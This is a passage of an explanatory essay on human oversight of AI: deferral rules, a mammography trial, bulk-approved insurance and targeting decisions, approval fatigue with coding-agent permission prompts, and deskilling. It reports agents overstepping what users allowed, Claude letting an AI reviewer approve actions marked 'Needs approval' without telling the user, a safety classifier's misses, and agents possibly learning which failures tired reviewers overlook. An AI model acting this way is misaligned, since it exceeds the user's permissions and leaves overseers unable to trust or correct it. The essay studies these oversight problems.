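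Later researchers extended the method to several experts. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), many of these extensions do not guarantee that training will find a perfect division of cases, even when the kind of model being used can represent one.

### Records, hard cases and workload

Learned deferral needs records of human decisions alongside the right answers, and many organisations don't have them. An insurer may never find out whether a claim it refused was valid. Madras and colleagues had trouble obtaining real decision data, so they tested their method on partly artificial data. They suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. But a model trained this way learns the strengths of an average reviewer rather than those of the reviewer on duty.

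The reviewer's 85% also comes from records made when she saw every kind of claim, but under the new system she reads handwritten bills all day. She might improve with practice, or she might tire and lose her sense of what an ordinary claim looks like. Sending her a random sample of the other claims would help keep the records up to date but reduce the savings.

Workload is an easier problem. The basic rule hands over a claim even if the reviewer is only a fraction of a percentage point more likely to be right. Both papers therefore allow a penalty for each referral. If the penalty is a tenth of that for an error, the handwritten bill still goes to the reviewer, because 0.15 + 0.10 is less than 0.30. If it is a fifth, the model keeps the claim. But a penalty doesn't cap the number of referrals, so a storm that brings in thousands of claims could still overwhelm her. If she has time for only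 150 of the 200 handwritten bills in the table, the model has to decide the other 50, and the insurer can expect seven or eight more errors.

### Why people delegate badly

The person could also decide which cases go to the machine. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) compared this arrangement with letting the machine decide, in an experiment with 449 online workers. Each worker labelled 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten options. Some were told how accurate an AI system was overall and could then hand it any image.

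| Arrangement | Images labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could hand images to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could hand images to people | 87.0% |

The AI followed a crude version of the deferral rule, handing an image to a person whenever its estimated chance of being right was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. It had no information about which images people found easy, but it estimated its own accuracy well enough to get close to the 89.9% accuracy that a perfect division of the images would have achieved.

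People lacked such an estimate. They handed over harder images more often, as they should, but only among images that at least 70% of people could label. Below that level, difficulty made no difference.

A second experiment, with 453 people, tested whether participants lacked a good strategy. When Fügener and colleagues advised them to hand over every image they weren't certain about, the share they handed over rose from 13% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the software chose which images to hand over, based on how certain participants said they were, accuracy was 77.5%, about the same as for the AI alone. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people were willing to use the AI but misjudged their own ability. That is probably right, although participants in the last group reported higher certainty than the others, possibly to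 stop the software from taking their images.

In early 2021, the team tested whether feedback would help. After each image, some participants saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the right one. They handed over 12.4% of images to the AI, compared with 12.0% for those without feedback, and were hardly more accurate. However, accuracy in both groups was below 55%, far lower than in the earlier experiments. If the participants were making less effort, this was a weak test of feedback.

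There is also reason for some caution about the 87% figure, because Fügener and colleagues calculated it afterwards, from people who had labelled all 100 images without knowing that an AI would use some of their answers. Nobody in the experiment labelled only the images that the AI found hard. The result also held in a simulation with blurred images. The AI's accuracy fell to 54% and people's was 48%, but letting the AI hand over images raised accuracy to about 63%.

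In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants were more likely to hand over a decision if they believed the AI would get it right, while knowing more about AI had no reliable effect. But a person who judges the AI's ability correctly can still delegate badly if she misjudges her own.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence from routine practice comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading of each mammogram by two radiologists.

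In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also switch on marks around suspicious areas after reading the image without them. The software allocated the radiologists' attention, but they always made the final decision. The cut-off for a second reader depended only on the AI's score, whereas learned deferral would have compared the AI's accuracy with the radiologists'.

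An interim analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, shows why a second reading was often unnecessary. Screening found 244 cancers among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group, 208 of them in mammograms with a score of 10. Radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. The number of readings fell by 44%.

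*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screenings.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
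|---|---|---|
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed mainly to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did.

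The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. The rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening otherwise, and finding those early is useful. Others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, with no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive kind that is most likely to be harmless, which is somewhat reassuring.

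The trial tested the division of readings and the use of scores and marks together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from each. Lång and colleagues deliberately let the score influence the radiologists, expecting low scores to reduce false alarms and high scores to reduce missed cancers. This risked too much deference, but the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women whose mammograms the software placed in its highest-risk category, despite instructions to recall all of them except obvious false alarms. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could still develop over time. The trial also used mostly experienced radiologists, one AI system and one make of mammography machine.

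A bolder division would let the software clear low-scoring exams alone. In the interim data, not having radiologists read exams scored 1 to 7 would have saved about two-thirds of the remaining readings and missed up to six of the 244 cancers. Another prospective study, ScreenTrustCAD, gives this idea some support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that AI alone found 98% as many cancers in that study as two radiologists did, which met the study's standard for being no worse.

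### Handing over a whole task

An insurer might instead ask an AI agent to clear a backlog of hospital claims. The agent would have to read documents, write to hospitals and make payments, so nobody could settle in advance which decisions to give the agent and which to give a person by comparing their accuracy on similar past cases.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) describes frameworks that explain people's willingness to hand over a task in terms of their motivation, the task's difficulty and risk, and their trust in the AI. That trust can rest on a misunderstanding of the AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports evidence that people expect a generative AI to choose as people would, and in particular as they would themselves. Someone who makes this mistake may delegate a choice to an AI that decides differently than she would have.

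In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind set out what the delegator and the delegate should settle beforehand. In their framework, a person or an AI agent can fill either role. They see delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work.

An agent's authority should depend largely on how serious a failure would be and whether anyone could undo it. The claims agent could have standing permission to draft letters, since an employee can discard a bad draft. Each large payment should require separate permission, perhaps after a person approves it. The agent should be able to read the claims in the backlog but not the whole customer database. If it asks a second agent to translate a bill, it should pass on access to that bill only.

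Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which the insurer should hand over a task only if someone can check the result precisely, and should otherwise split it into smaller parts until each can be checked. Software can test whether a payment matches the rates in a policy, but not whether a claimant's account of an accident is believable, so that judgment might stay with an employee. The two sides should also agree on whether the insurer will monitor only the results or the steps as well. Monitoring the steps costs more but makes sense for long or critical tasks.

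Splitting a task doesn't always make it easier to check. An agent handling a dispute could write every letter accurately and politely and still pursue the wrong hospital. Tomašev and colleagues accept that people will disagree about subjective work even when the criteria are precise, and that some errors will surface long after the task is finished. They suggest arbitration and a deposit that the agent's side loses if its work is bad.

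Accountability gets harder when agents delegate to other agents. In the framework by Tomašev and colleagues, each agent answers to whoever gave it the task, including for work it passed on. A person can't realistically audit an agent three steps down the chain, so they propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the person for renewed authority. But software has no money to pay damages, so accepting liability means something only if a company or an insurer has agreed to pay, and the contract has to name that party before the work begins.

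Tomašev and colleagues propose the framework but don't test it in an experiment. They would skip most of it for short, predictable tasks with little at stake, because the negotiating and checking could take more effort than the task is worth.

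## Approving machine proposals at high volume and speed

An insurer that gives an AI agent a backlog of claims may have an employee approve each decision before it takes effect, but her approval can mean very little.

By the time a claim reaches her, the agent has decided which documents to read, what to recommend and what to put in its summary. If the summary leaves out a hospital letter that contradicts the recommendation, she will find out only by going through the file herself.

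She may not have time for that. If a proper check takes four minutes, she can do 120 in an eight-hour day. If the agent sends her 1,200 claims a day, she can either spend 24 seconds on each or check a tenth of them properly and approve the rest without checking them. If she checks only a tenth, she would miss about nine-tenths of the agent's errors even if her checks were perfect, and her name would be on all 1,200 decisions.

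Refusing a machine's recommendation takes longer than approving it, and a reviewer who refuses may have to write down her reasons and explain to a manager why her queue is growing.

### Targets approved in seconds

When American Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the missile system's threat classification had already settled most of what they had to decide. The crews had noticed signs that the system was unreliable, but a reviewer with only a few seconds may not notice such signs.

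The best-known recent example is Lavender, a system that produced lists of potential targets for the Israeli army from large amounts of data during the war in Gaza. Jovchevski and colleagues cite 2024 reporting that analysts often approved its targets with minimal scrutiny, sometimes after a few seconds. The army disputed the reporting and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said that army rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

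Some scholars have called the reported approvals automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues don't apply that term to people who have no time to check. They argue that if the analysts had no time, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system. On this view, training analysts to be more vigilant would achieve little, because the problem lies with whoever set the pace. But a short review doesn't by itself show that the analyst had no choice. An analyst who took ten seconds but could have taken an hour might still be showing automation bias.

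### Insurance denials signed in bulk

The American health insurer Cigna has used software called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to review claims. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported, citing internal documents and former executives, that the company's doctors were rejecting claims without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told them. A lawsuit alleges that doctors could deny claims in batches at about one a second, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

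Cigna has said that PxDx is a simple tool that checks codes for common, low-cost procedures and speeds up payments to doctors. It has also said that the review doesn't deny anyone care because it happens after treatment, but a denial can still leave the patient with the bill. If a claim can be settled by matching two codes, a doctor who reads the file will rarely change the result, but the doctor's signature also adds nothing. One second isn't enough time for a doctor to assess a claim that does need medical judgment.

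The lawsuit, which patients filed in California in July 2023, alleges that state law required Cigna to examine the claims individually. The allegations remain unproven. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton) reports that the judge threw out part of the case but let the plaintiffs amend their complaint. According to the joint filing in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, and the two sides were coordinating witness interviews with a second PxDx class action in Connecticut. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on October 30 to let them represent 3 million people.

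Another insurance case shows how an employer can discourage staff from disagreeing with an algorithm. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes internal documents from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary whose algorithm predicts how long a patient will need rehabilitation. In 2023 the company reportedly aimed to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. Even employees with full authority to overrule the algorithm would then have good reason to follow it.

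Reviewers may also hear little about their mistakes. According to the same newsletter, private Medicare plans denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, and patients appealed only about 12% of those denials but won more than 80% of the appeals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that 80% of all denials were wrong, but nobody re-examined most of the denials that patients didn't appeal.

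### Permission requests from coding agents

Coding agents provide much better data, because the software records every approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, long asked users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. It warned of approval fatigue, in which people who receive many requests pay less attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure had reached 97% by August.

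A low override rate like this one doesn't prove that people are inattentive, since most of the requests may be harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which is better evidence of how attentive they are, although people can dislike a plan for many reasons besides safety.

Anthropic also tested attention directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, changing the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command. It then compared the testers with auto mode, in which an AI classifier judges whether each action is safe and approves or blocks it in the user's place.

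| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. If the testers had also reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the combined share caught would have risen only to 89.6%. The testers caught 5% of the commands the classifier missed and 15% of those it caught, so both seem to have tended to miss the same commands.

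The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, but someone who clicks through everything may reach the fiftieth request sooner, which could explain part of the drop.

Anthropic was using these results to argue for its own product. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A developer protecting her company's database would probably catch more than 13.6%, but the study can't show how much more.

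Experience changes how people supervise the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to the version of the study in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). With experience, users seem to move from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong ("on the loop"). Some of the change may only reflect people learning to turn off the default setting, and a higher interruption rate doesn't show that they interrupted the right actions. Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new sessions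 on Anthropic's individual and team plans, so many new users now start on the loop.

Even an attentive user may be unable to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the request was too uninformative to judge. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

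A request may not contain the information the user needs to judge it, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. Sending a spreadsheet to a supplier looks harmless unless the user remembers that the agent copied everyone's salaries into it an hour earlier.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that problems like these follow from how developers build agents. They think somebody has to watch agents at work, because agents can do damaging or irreversible things and nobody can test every sequence of steps in advance. This job falls to the user, who is also trying to get her own work done. Each time the agent asks for approval, she has to judge the step as an expert would, foresee its side effects, and remember the plan and everything the agent has already done. The information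 she needs is scattered across long logs that appear faster than she can read them.

They then argue that overseeing the agent makes the user worse at it. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" (1983), the idea that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. A user who mostly approves routine steps loses track of what the agent is doing, and so is less likely to notice a step she should refuse.

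Training could then make the problem worse, because developers often treat people's approval as a sign that an agent has done well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which encourage the next user to look even less closely. An agent might also learn which failures people tend to miss. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval is used as a measure of correctness.

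Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also don't think better explanations will be enough, because reading them takes the same attention that is running out. Others expect well-aligned agents to make oversight unnecessary, but Mitchell and colleagues answer that developers can't rely on human preferences to align agents if the people supplying those preferences are worn out.

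The first part of this argument has the best support. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is consistent with approval fatigue, and the reports of damaged files show why people stop reading requests. The evidence that overseeing agents wears people down over longer periods is weaker, and much of it comes from developers' own accounts and studies of other uses of AI, such as writing essays. The training loop is a plausible hypothesis, but Mitchell and colleagues don't identify an agent that has gone through it. Interruptions also rise among experienced users, which doesn't fit well with the idea that agents simply push people out of the loop.

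### Fewer and better-placed approvals

Mitchell and colleagues support asking people for approval less often as part of the solution. They would let agents act freely within set limits, have people review finished batches of work, and leave mechanical checks to software.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to show how sending a human reviewer fewer actions could be safer. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request until she reaches 20%. When an automated guard sent her all 125 actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent her only the 64% it rated riskiest and let the rest run, 42% of the dangerous ones did. With a reviewer who stayed perfectly reliable for 50 requests, the best share to send was 72%. But Turan assumed the reviewer's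 decline rather than measuring it, so the simulation doesn't show that real people would do better with fewer requests.

An experiment with real people was less encouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. A second group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. For a third group, a model approved eight safe actions and passed the other ten to the participant.

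| | Average requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| Set rules first | 10.9 | 40% |
| Model approved some actions | 10.0 | 54% |

The people who set rules saw fewer approval requests than the people who judged every action, but they also blocked fewer of the unrequested actions. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most of the unrequested actions still came to them for approval, and they approved two-thirds of the ones they saw. The group that judged every action approved 40%. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

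This was a poor test of fatigue, since 18 requests are probably too few to tire anyone. Some of the unrequested actions were also fairly harmless, like calling the airport to confirm a flight. But the experiment suggests that people won't necessarily examine requests more carefully when there are fewer of them.

Where approvals are required may matter more than how many there are. In Claude Code's auto mode, Claude can freely read files and edit those inside the project, because the user can review and undo the edits. A classifier checks riskier actions, such as running commands or using outside services. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

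This saves attention, but when Anthropic tested the classifier in March on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes another option, in which people approve a plan instead of each step. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people do engage with plans. But approving a plan protects the user only if the agent follows it, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that the agent would.

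In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that how closely practitioners checked an agent's actions depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. They recommend that tools make it clearer which actions a user can undo. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because someone who has approved 20 actions may just be tired.

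People also need to know which approvals they have given up. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that Claude sometimes let an AI reviewer approve actions the user had set to "Needs approval", such as creating an email draft, and didn't tell the user.

### When a sign-off distracts from other safeguards

Moving an approval to a better place won't help if the machine has already made the judgments that matter. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) argues that agents built on language models would make those judgments if armies used them to find targets. (The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.) Such an agent might combine drone video, intercepted messages and patrol reports. It would decide which sensor to use next, how to reconcile conflicting reports, when it had enough evidence and when to consult a person.

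Davidovic compares the person who makes the final decision on a strike to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene of a murder and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out the video that proves he was elsewhere. The prosecutor charges an innocent man, mainly because of what the officer chose to leave out. Davidovic thinks human judgment has to help explain a strike, not just come before it. She concludes that a final sign-off on evidence an agent has selected doesn't provide the human judgment that proposed international rules on weapons call for.

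She also doubts that people could supervise the agent as it worked. They would need another AI system to keep up with it, and would end up judging whether that system was working rather than whether a target was legitimate.

Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic. She calls nominal human involvement "window dressing" and argues that insisting on it distracts from other ways to reduce the risk. These include tougher testing of the agents and of the teams that use them, restrictions that a language model can't reinterpret, and limits on how far human judgment can be from the outcome.

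Her analogy also suggests that a final decision can still be meaningful when the person making it has the time and means to check the evidence. A prosecutor with enough time can ask whether the suspect has an alibi. Commanders have always depended on staff who filter information for them, but they can question the staff or ask for the original reports. An officer with access to the raw video and an hour to study it can judge a proposal instead of just signing it. Davidovic's argument is therefore strongest where decisions have to be fast, which is also where armies have most reason to want agents. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have adopted agents for this work, although the US defence department's January 2026 strategy includes plans to develop them for battle management.

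Davidovic offers little direct evidence for the claim that sign-offs distract from other safeguards, which is a prediction about how institutions behave. An army could require a sign-off and also test its systems thoroughly, but one that relies on the sign-off to catch mistakes has less reason to test them. Anthropic's figures suggest that the value of a weak check depends on what other safeguards are in place. The testers would have stopped 143 dangerous commands with no other safeguard, but would have added only six to those the classifier stopped.

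## What long reliance does to skill and independent judgment

The testers in Anthropic's coding study caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, but a night's rest would probably have restored their attention. Someone who works with a machine for years may lose the skill she needs to judge its answers, which is harder to recover. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse once a machine performs the task.

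### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) discusses computer-run industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She argues that designers automate every task they can, which leaves the human operator with the remaining tasks and the new duties of watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

An operator who takes over from a plant's automatic controls needs skills she no longer practises. An experienced operator changes a process with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a novice. Her knowledge of the plant fades too, because people easily recall only what they use often. She also lacks a feel for what the process is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes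 early to get that feel.

When the operator of an automated system has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, and she needs more skill than on a normal day. But automation has left her only the rare, hard cases and removed the routine practice that would have prepared her for them.

Watching the system is also hard. According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them log the readings doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If managers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, she has no good way of telling which of its decisions to reject.

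Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on training. She also noted a concern that the first people to supervise automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual work, which later generations wouldn't have. An insurer could face the same problem when reviewers who settled thousands of claims before it adopted AI are succeeded by recruits who may never have settled one alone. Mitchell and colleagues build on the same reasoning in their argument about people who oversee AI agents.

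### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a survey of American health workers reported by Scientific American, 70% of nurses and 77% of doctors worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

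*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. The software was on some days and off on others. In the three months before it was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

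*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such drop in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations that found a polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
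|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Something other than AI could explain the Polish drop, because other things also changed between the two periods the study compared. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking. The centres with the highest detection rates also had the largest drops, so their rates may have returned to normal after an unusually good few months.

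The result for examinations *with* AI is ambiguous too. The detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before AI arrived, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that deskilling may have made AI look better than it is in randomised trials, by worsening the results of doctors who worked without it. In one such trial, which Sánchez describes, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. If Budzyń and colleagues are right, the usual test of augmentation is flawed, because the "person alone" may be someone whose work AI has already changed. But busier clinics, or patients with fewer adenomas, would also have lowered the Polish rates both with and without AI.

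Three months also seems too short for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the Polish doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. These doctors were still using AI on other days, while those in the Norwegian trial had stopped. A lapse of attention could disappear quickly once doctors stopped using AI, which may be why the Norwegian trial didn't find one.

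The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a small lasting effect. For experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, so the trial is evidence against a lasting effect that large. However, the trial didn't count polyps smaller than 5 mm, which are probably the easiest to miss.

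In a letter responding to the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest calling the change "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on software to spot growths may put less effort into spotting them and more into exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong, and they recommend regular practice without it. Skill reallocation may well describe how doctors adapt, but it wouldn't help a patient examined when the software was off. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues agree that their study could only generate hypotheses, and they call for rigorous trials.

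### Getting used to answers

People may also stop looking for errors they could still recognise. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers or both. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), he explains that people given direct answers relied on the system more over time, and that this reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors when it later gave wrong answers.

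Since the errors were obvious, these people had probably formed a habit of accepting answers rather than lost the ability to judge them. Spatola warns that such a system can weaken people's vigilance yet look successful because it speeds up work. An insurer whose software simply displayed "refuse" might see its reviewers get through more claims every month, and learn of the problem only when the software started making mistakes.

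Studies of writing and critical thinking have attracted more attention, but their evidence of lasting harm is weaker. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions and had more trouble quoting from their own essays. But they may have done less of the work without becoming worse at writing. In a final session, the ChatGPT users had to write unaided and the unaided writers could use ChatGPT, but only 18 participants returned, too few to establish a lasting effect.

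*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) reports a survey of 319 people who used AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. These correlations rely on self-reports, so they don't show that AI caused anyone to think less critically.

### When AI support teaches

AI can also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed independently after training with or without AI. Those who had trained with AI did better on measures of quality, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

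In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found polyps more often after using AI than before (36.3% against 31.9%), but the improvement almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors who had found polyps least often at the start did few of the later examinations, which raised the group's average. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection rates didn't decline after AI was introduced. The doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster than before, although three years of practice may explain some of that.

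Bainbridge thought that working knowledge develops only through use and feedback. If she was right, AI is likely to teach a skill when trainees try the task before seeing the software's answer. A trainee who searches the bowel wall herself and then sees the software mark a growth she missed gets practice and feedback, but one who waits for the mark gets little practice at searching.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

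Losing a skill doesn't have to make someone less independent. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. They are more concerned about AI that leaves people with false beliefs, value judgments that aren't really their own, or actions that go against their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into caring less about nature, or write a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

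Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for such effects in 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated each remaining conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, it was to rate the potential as severe for beliefs if Claude confirmed a delusion, and for actions if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

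More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This is a lenient test, because a model that rated everything "mild" would also be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

Severe potential for distortion was rare. The most common kind, distortion of beliefs, appeared at that level in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

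Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual distortion even less often, in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs, 0.018% for actions and none for values. Some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and ended relationships or confronted people because of them. Others sent partners or relatives messages Claude had written, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and a user who regretted a message might never have told Claude.

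In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion were rated positively more often than average. So were conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, probably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Conversations with signs that users had acted against their values were rated positively less often than average, in many cases because the users already regretted what they had done.

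Training a chatbot to maximise such ratings could therefore encourage the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were.

Distortion was also more common among users who treated Claude as an authority or depended on it in daily life. But this doesn't show that reliance caused it, because people in a crisis may both depend more on a chatbot and be easier to mislead. Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common in conversations that users rated. Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why, and the mix of users leaving ratings may have changed.

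### Why a group may stop checking

Someone who stops checking AI output can still benefit from colleagues who check theirs. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) uses game theory to model what happens when everyone has this option.

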